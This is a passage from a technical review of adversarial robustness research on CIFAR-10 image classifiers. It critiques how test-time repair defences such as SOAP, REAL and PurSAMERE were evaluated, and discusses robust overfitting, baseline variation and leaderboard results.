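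SOAP was therefore robust almost entirely to attacks that did not target the repair. It also adds much more computation at inference than Shi and colleagues suggest when they call the addition practically negligible. SOAP runs five steps for each of eleven repair budgets, with two versions of the image, which takes 110 forward and backward passes before it classifies the image.

Accuracy with the reverse attack could not drop as far because its classifier was already robust. Part of the reported gain arose because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it fails to fool a classifier. It fails on about 60% of the images for this classifier, so most of the supposedly attacked images that Mao and colleagues repaired were clean. This explains why repaired accuracy was highest under AutoAttack.

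Croce and colleagues replaced these clean images with the most damaging ones their attack had found, even if those had not fooled the static model. Attacks computed without the repair then left the defended model with 63.9% accuracy, 4.5 points above the static model's 59.4%. The gain disappeared when they attacked the full defence with BPDA and averaged each gradient over 16 random runs, which lowered accuracy to 58.4%. With the random choices fixed, accuracy was 56.4%, so randomness seems to account for about two points of the 58.4%.

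They conclude that the repair weakens the classifier. The one-point deficit is too small to be sure of that, but there is no sign of a benefit to justify 407 times the inference time.

The re-evaluation's one important limitation is its smaller batch size. Mao and colleagues repaired images in batches of 512, using the other images in the batch for the contrastive comparison. Croce and colleagues had to use batches of 50 to fit the test on a single graphics processor, and fewer comparison images may weaken the repair. However, their results with the smaller batches closely matched the published ones under the original kind of attack (67.0% against 67.79%, and 63.9% against 63.83%), so batch size probably doesn't explain the lost gain.

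The source of the comparison images may matter more. In the released code, they come from the same attacked batch, so the attacker controls them. When Croce and colleagues used separate images that the attacker couldn't change, the repair did not improve on the static model, even under attacks that ignored the repair. The original gain may therefore have depended on drawing comparison images from the attacked batch, which isn't possible in a system that classifies one image at a time.

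The other rows of the table show other ways a test can mislead. The anti-adversary defence makes the classifier more confident in the class it has already chosen, so it cannot change the prediction, apart from rounding errors. It flattens the loss, which defeats attacks that rely on the network's scores. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

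ADP was originally tested with both BPDA and EoT. But its repair is differentiable, so an attacker can compute the true gradient instead of treating the repair as if it did nothing. Ten steps of APGD with the true gradient, averaged over 200 random runs, lowered accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%. BPDA only approximates the gradient, so a defence that survives it may fail against a better attack.

Croce and colleagues recommend testing any test-time defence as follows:

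1. Attack the static model and pass every resulting image to the defence, including those that did not fool the static model.
2. Run black-box attacks, at least one of which uses only the predicted label.
3. Attack the full defence with its true gradients wherever possible, using several losses and restarts.
4. If those gradients fail, try BPDA with different approximations, including gradients from the intermediate images.
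5. Average over any randomness, or fix it.

An attack designed to defeat the defence should do at least as much damage as one designed without considering it. If it does less, as in the tests by Mao and colleagues, the attack needs improvement.

### Repair guided by confidence

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, add a second signal to SOAP. Their method, REAL, uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low when the network is confident:

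H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over the classes

On clean images, confident predictions are usually right. On attacked images they are often wrong, because PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has already made a mistake. REAL therefore first makes the network less confident, then more confident again, while lowering the pretext loss throughout:

- First stage: minimise L_pretext − β₁ · H
- Second stage: minimise L_pretext + β₂ · H

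The weight β₁ is largest when the network starts out very confident, and β₂ is largest when it is unsure. REAL repeats the two stages for up to five rounds. It skips the repair for images that already have a low pretext loss and low entropy.

On ResNet-18, REAL was more accurate than SOAP under PGD on the unrepaired network (62.43% versus 51.42%) but less accurate on clean images (78.82% versus 84.07%). Most of both differences came from REAL's stopping rule, which lets it stop as soon as the pretext loss is low enough and the predicted class has changed. This helps if the first prediction was wrong, but on a correctly classified clean image, any change of class is an error. In the ablation, adding the stopping rule raised accuracy under PGD from 54.44% to 61.20% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.16% to 77.79%.

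Ma and colleagues tested their repair against an attacker who knows about it. They copied the BPDA attack that Croce and colleagues had used on SOAP, including the averaging over intermediate images and the 1,000 steps.

| Defence under BPDA | ResNet-18 (%) | WRN-28-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 17.2 |
| SOAP | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| SOAP with REAL | 18.7 | 20.5 |

REAL improves on SOAP in this test by 15.1 and 9.2 points. But its accuracy of 18.7% is far below the 45.4% that Stutz and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached under AutoAttack after ordinary adversarial training with early stopping. On the larger network, REAL is only 3.3 points better than no defence.

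The figures without a defence also look too high. Shi and colleagues measured 3.55% accuracy under PGD-20 for their label-consistency WRN-28-10 without repair, and a 1,000-step attack computed against the unrepaired network should leave less than that, rather than 17.2%. Perhaps Ma and colleagues computed the attack against the repaired network and then tested it on the unrepaired one. If the attack was instead weak, REAL's true accuracy could be well below 18.7%.

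Their explanation adds to this doubt. They write that the two entropy stages make it "harder for attackers to identify the gradient direction". This describes gradient masking, so the next test should use attacks that don't need the gradient. REAL also raises inference time from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds per image, adding to SOAP's already very high computational demands.

Ma and colleagues also added their entropy stages to ADP and report at least 92% accuracy under every attack in that comparison, almost the same as on clean images. The comparison used the standard attacks, and Ma and colleagues report no BPDA result for this combination. Plain ADP's accuracy fell to 33.7% when Croce and colleagues attacked through its repair step, so the 92% is weak evidence of robustness.

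### Repair methods in 2026

Newer work mostly replaces the classifier's pretext task with a separate generative model, and tests against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the repair, have become more common. *TARO* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, and optimises each test image using the model's behaviour at several noise levels. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier diffusion-based repairs under adaptive ℓ∞ attacks, and high accuracy on clean images.

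*PurSAMERE* (2026) is closer to SOAP because it repairs an image by lowering a reconstruction error. It looks for an image whose error stays low under small further changes, which should make the result less sensitive to the attack. On CIFAR-10, raising the repair strength from 2 to 3 increases accuracy under a 20-step BPDA attack from 48.17% to 69.08% but lowers clean accuracy from 91.18% to 85.68%.

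Under 200 steps of BPDA, the strongest setting of *PurSAMERE* kept 67.9% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 37.65% to 47.7% for three earlier repair methods. The comparison isn't exact because the attack on the earlier methods also averaged over 20 random runs per step. Because the attack targeted the repair, this result is better evidence than the original results for SOAP or the reverse attack. But ADP had a similar accuracy under BPDA, 69.71%, and an attack using its true gradients cut that in half, so *PurSAMERE* needs the same test.

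## Checking a gain against the baseline and other defences

The gain from a pretext task is the difference in robust accuracy between a network trained with the task and a baseline trained without it, so a weak baseline makes the gain look larger. Chance variation between training runs can lower the baseline's robust accuracy by about a percentage point, and training it for too long can lower it by much more.

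### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that adversarially trained networks get worse on attacked test images as training continues, which rarely happens on clean test images with standard training. They trained a Wide Residual Network on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 and measured its accuracy under ten-step PGD. Robust test accuracy rose to 56.8% just after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs, while accuracy on attacked training images kept improving.

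Stutz and colleagues later measured this robust overfitting. The 8.2 points lost here are more than the gain that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for rotation prediction. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three other datasets, including losses of 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet.

Early stopping avoids most of the loss in robust accuracy by keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that has the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. A thousand held-out images were enough for a ResNet-18. The checkpoint chosen with them scored 53.1% on the test images, while the best checkpoint, chosen using the test images themselves, scored 53.3%.

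Most of the gain first reported for TRADES also seems to come from comparing an early TRADES checkpoint with a baseline that had trained for too long. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES and listed 47.0% for ordinary adversarial training, a gain of 9.6 points. Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary adversarial training early and got 57.7% under the same 20-step attack. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

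The table also covers several regularisers tested on ResNet-18, with the reported error rates converted to robust accuracy. An ℓ2 penalty discourages large weights, cutout hides a random patch of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last row adds 500,000 unlabelled images, with class labels guessed by an ordinary classifier.

| Training | Average of last five epochs (%) | Best epoch on test images (%) |
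|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 penalty | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| Cutout | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| Mixup | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 52.9 | 59.8 |

Without early stopping, all three regularisers end up below the 53.1% that the plain network reaches with early stopping. When they are also stopped early, they improve on that figure by at most 0.4 points. Stutz and colleagues found a similar pattern for rotation prediction.

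### Which checkpoint each study reported

The studies of pretext tasks chose their checkpoints in different ways.

| Study | Use of the pretext task | Checkpoint reported | Robust gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Joint training, rotation | Not stated | +5.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Pretraining, three tasks | Highest clean accuracy | +2.4 to +3.8 |
| Kucer and colleagues | Joint training, rotation | Highest clean accuracy on held-out images | +0.9 |
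| Jiang and colleagues | Pretraining, Selfie | Highest robust accuracy on held-out images | +0.5 |
| Stutz and colleagues | Joint training, rotation | Last epoch | +5.7 |
| Stutz and colleagues | Joint training, rotation | Highest robust accuracy on held-out images | −2.2 |

The two rows with proper early stopping show the smallest gains, but the studies also differ in other ways. Early stopping doesn't remove every benefit of self-supervision, since contrastive pretraining still added 3.5 points under PGD in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues.

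Choosing the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy tends to select a late one that has already overfitted. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) describes how, during robust overfitting, clean accuracy keeps rising on both training and test images while robust accuracy on test images falls.

The baseline in *Adversarial Robustness* may have overfitted. Chen and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 30 and 50. Their baseline checkpoint comes from epoch 99. The pretrained networks had all layers adversarially fine-tuned, and their checkpoints come from epochs 45 to 60. If robust accuracy peaked soon after the first cut, as it did for Rice and colleagues, the baseline had almost 70 epochs to overfit and the pretrained networks had 15 to 30. Some of the reported gain would then come from the choice of checkpoint.

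That is an inference, and a figure caption in the paper counts against it. The caption describes the same epoch counts as the training needed for the best *robust* accuracy. If the caption is right, the baseline was still becoming more robust at epoch 99 and overfitting can't explain the gain. According to the text, however, the researchers chose the networks by clean accuracy. They may have done so on the test set, because the text defines clean accuracy on the test images, even though they had set aside a tenth of the training images for validation. Their supplement gives results for networks chosen by robust accuracy, which allow a fairer comparison.

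Hendrycks and colleagues do not report the number of epochs or the checkpoint used for their 2019 result, but they do say that they lowered the learning rate gradually, along a cosine curve. Rice and colleagues found that networks trained on smoother schedules still overfitted, only less abruptly, and that their best checkpoints were worse than with sudden cuts in the learning rate. So if the 2019 figures come from the last epoch, the baseline had probably overfitted. The small gain on top of TRADES would also be consistent with this, provided the TRADES networks were early checkpoints like those of Zhang and colleagues.

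Only Stutz and colleagues directly tested whether overfitting explains the 5.6 points, by comparing rotation prediction with and without early stopping. Their result supports this explanation, but they used a weaker version of the rotation task and only 1,000 test images. Nobody seems to have repeated the original four-rotation method with early stopping, so overfitting is still only the most likely explanation.

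### How much baselines differ

Ordinary adversarial training gives quite different results in different studies, even with the same architecture and attack budget. On WRN-40-2, the baseline scored 46.43% in Kucer and colleagues' study and 44.8% in Hendrycks and colleagues'. This difference of 1.6 points is larger than the gain from adding rotation to TRADES (1.22 points) or the ten-run average gain on ResNet-18 (0.88). It is also most of the 2.0 points that Kucer and colleagues gained from rotation on WRN-40-2.

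Baselines also differ within one research group. The two papers by Kucer and colleagues give four robust accuracies for a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255: 44.01%, 44.69%, 46.00% (the average of ten runs) and 46.06%. The preprint lists the rotation network with 48.11% robust accuracy in two tables. Its gain is 3.4 points over the 44.69% baseline in one table and 4.1 points over the 44.01% baseline in the other.

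The early-stopped ResNet-18 of Rice and colleagues is a harder test. With no second task, it reached 53.1%, which is 6.2 points above the ten-run average for the rotation network of Kucer and colleagues. Rice and colleagues used a ten-step attack and Kucer and colleagues a 20-step one, but that probably explains little of the gap, because Rice and colleagues found their own attack slightly more effective than the 20-step one used for TRADES. Rice and colleagues also used a slightly different variant of ResNet-18 and trained it on 49,000 images, while Kucer and colleagues held out 7,500 images and trained on 42,500. Kucer and colleagues also chose checkpoints by clean accuracy, which may account for much of the rest.

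The same early-stopped baseline also beats the 2019 rotation network's 50.4%, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the rotation network uses WRN-40-2, a much smaller architecture. A researcher testing a pretext task should therefore compare the baseline with the best published result for the same architecture, and fix the baseline first if it falls several points short.

### Matching the computation

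A method that uses more computation should also beat a baseline that spends the same amount in some other way. With its four rotated copies, the full 2019 method takes 44 forward and backward passes per image, against 11 for ordinary adversarial training, so the baseline could have four times its usual computation. Spending this on four times as many epochs would be a poor comparison, since longer training makes robust overfitting worse. There are better ways to spend it:

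- **More attack steps.** With 43 PGD steps and one update, the baseline also uses 44 passes, and the finished network stays the same size.
- **A wider network.** Doubling the number of channels roughly quadruples the work in a convolutional layer, so the equivalent of WRN-40-2 would be WRN-40-4. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks kept reaching higher robust accuracy at their best checkpoints.
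- **Several training runs.** The researcher can train four baselines, perhaps with different settings, and keep the one with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images.

The wider network takes as much computation to train as the network with the rotation head, but about four times as much for every prediction, because the rotation head is used only during training. When computation at test time is fixed, the other two are better comparisons.

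Repeated runs matter most when the claimed gain is small. The best joint designs of Kucer and colleagues need about 22 passes per image, enough for two ordinary training runs. Their baseline had a standard deviation of 0.79 points between runs. If results are normally distributed, the better of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping the better of two baseline runs would therefore add at most about 0.45 points on average, roughly half of the 0.88-point gain from rotation. The real benefit would be smaller, because the run that scores better on held-out images is not always the better one.

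The objection that the 2019 method uses extra computation is weaker for the version that needs less computation, in which the attack ignores the rotation head. That version uses 14 passes, which a baseline with 13 attack steps would match.

Pretraining needs a different calculation because it can shorten the fine-tuning that follows. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning from rotation pretraining took 46 epochs instead of 99, which saves 53 × 11 = 583 passes per image. Pretraining on clean images takes one pass per epoch, so it could run for 583 epochs before it cancelled that saving. Adversarial pretraining with ten steps would cancel it in 53. But an early-stopped baseline might also finish in about half the time, in which case pretraining would save no passes.

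None of these three groups reports a baseline with matched computation. Such a comparison could easily matter for the 2019 method, since a network with four times the computation might recover several of the 5.6 points.

### Extra images and larger networks

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) uses unlabelled images more directly, to train the classification task itself rather than a pretext task. An ordinary classifier predicts the class of each image, and adversarial training then uses these predictions as if they were correct labels.

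Rice and colleagues tested training with 500,000 extra images on the same ResNet-18 as their other methods. The best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint without the extra images. This gain of 6.5 points is probably slightly too high, because they chose the best epoch on the test images and robust accuracy varied between epochs, with a spread of 4.3 points over the last five. Still, it was the only method they tried that clearly improved on early stopping.

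Unlabelled images seem to help less when a network uses them for a pretext task than when it trains on them with guessed class labels. Chen and colleagues took their extra pretraining images from the same collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, and gained only 1.0 point. The comparison is rough because they used fewer images and a different network.

Extra images can also come from a generative model, which can produce as many as the researcher's budget allows. The next table compares networks with and without extra images under AutoAttack at 8/255. The figures for Carmon and colleagues and for the ResNet-18 with generated images come from an older copy of the RobustBench table in *Initial Query*, a page on researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. *Auto-ART* (2026), a study of automated robustness testing, lists the two larger networks with generated images.

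| Network | Extra images | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, better augmentation | None | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| ResNet-18 | 100 million generated | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| WRN-28-10 | Generated | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| WRN-70-16 | Generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| WRN-28-10, Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.69 | 59.53 |

ResNet-18 is 6.0 points more accurate under attack when trained with generated images. Moving to WRN-28-10 adds another 4.9 points, and moving to WRN-70-16 adds 2.7 more. Carmon and colleagues' network beats the larger TRADES network by 6.5 points under attack and 4.8 on clean images. Clean accuracy rises at every step too. These comparisons are between finished systems, which can differ in details besides size and data.

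Joint training with a pretext task, by comparison, has added one or two points under PGD in the better-controlled experiments, usually with a small loss of clean accuracy. The strongest pretraining result, from AdvCL, was a gain of 3.6 points under AutoAttack. Pretext tasks need no new images and do not slow the finished classifier. Larger networks are slower to use, but extra images increase only the computation needed for training.

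Published defences often combine several of these improvements, so a high score may be weak evidence for the method in the title. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) addressed this in *Does simple trump complex?*, a study of two methods that push images further from the classifier's decision boundary. The more complex method originally used ten million generated images and averaged the network's weights over training. They removed both, then added its remaining components to the simpler method step by step. Studies of pretext tasks need to separate components in the same way, particularly for methods like GAT that change both the task and the loss weights.

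### The best robust accuracy in 2026

According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at 8/255 as of July 2026 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. It is a very large Wide Residual Network (WRN-94-16) with MeanSparse, a method that makes a trained network's features sparser. The network trained with 300 million synthetic images reached 73.71%.

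Wang reports a higher figure, 76.4%, for a network with an added distance-based classifier. That result comes from a quarter of the test images and a special set of attacks, so it isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard scores. The unmodified network scored 74.1% in Wang's test and 73.71% on the leaderboard, which suggests Wang's test is slightly easier.

No leading method appears to use a pretext task. The strongest entries rely on scale, generated images, changes to the classification loss, or adjustments to a network after training. The three-network ensemble of Chen and colleagues scores almost 24 points below the leader. Most of that gap reflects six years of larger networks and more data, so it doesn't measure how good the pretext tasks are. But a pretext task would now have to improve a far stronger classifier to be useful at the top of the table.

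Bunzel argues that robustness papers should also report results for a normally trained network, to show how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks averaged 7.6 points less clean accuracy than normal networks of the same or a similar architecture. The rotation network of Hendrycks and colleagues had a larger drop, 11.3 points below their normal network.

### Pretext tasks on top of stronger defences

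The tests of pretext tasks on networks that already use extra data come from studies of repair at test time. Lawhon and colleagues gained 1.7 points by adding repair to Carmon and colleagues' classifier, which was trained with unlabelled images, but they measured the gain with an attack that did not account for the repair. A similar gain, on a classifier also trained with unlabelled images, disappeared when Croce and colleagues attacked through the repair step.

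No study seems to have tested whether adding a self-supervised task during training still improves robustness when the classifier also learns from extra images. The studies of joint rotation training don't also train the classifier on unlabelled or generated images, and the pretraining studies that use extra images don't give those images guessed labels and add them to a fully labelled training set.

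The effect may be small. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* found that robust overfitting disappeared when training included the 500,000 images of Carmon and colleagues. With that much data, rotation prediction would add little if it helps mainly by limiting overfitting, but some gain should remain if it also teaches features that class labels don't.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by training a WRN-28-10 on generated images with and without a rotation head, several times each. Both versions would need the same amount of computation and the same early-stopping rule, and the final comparison should use AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images.
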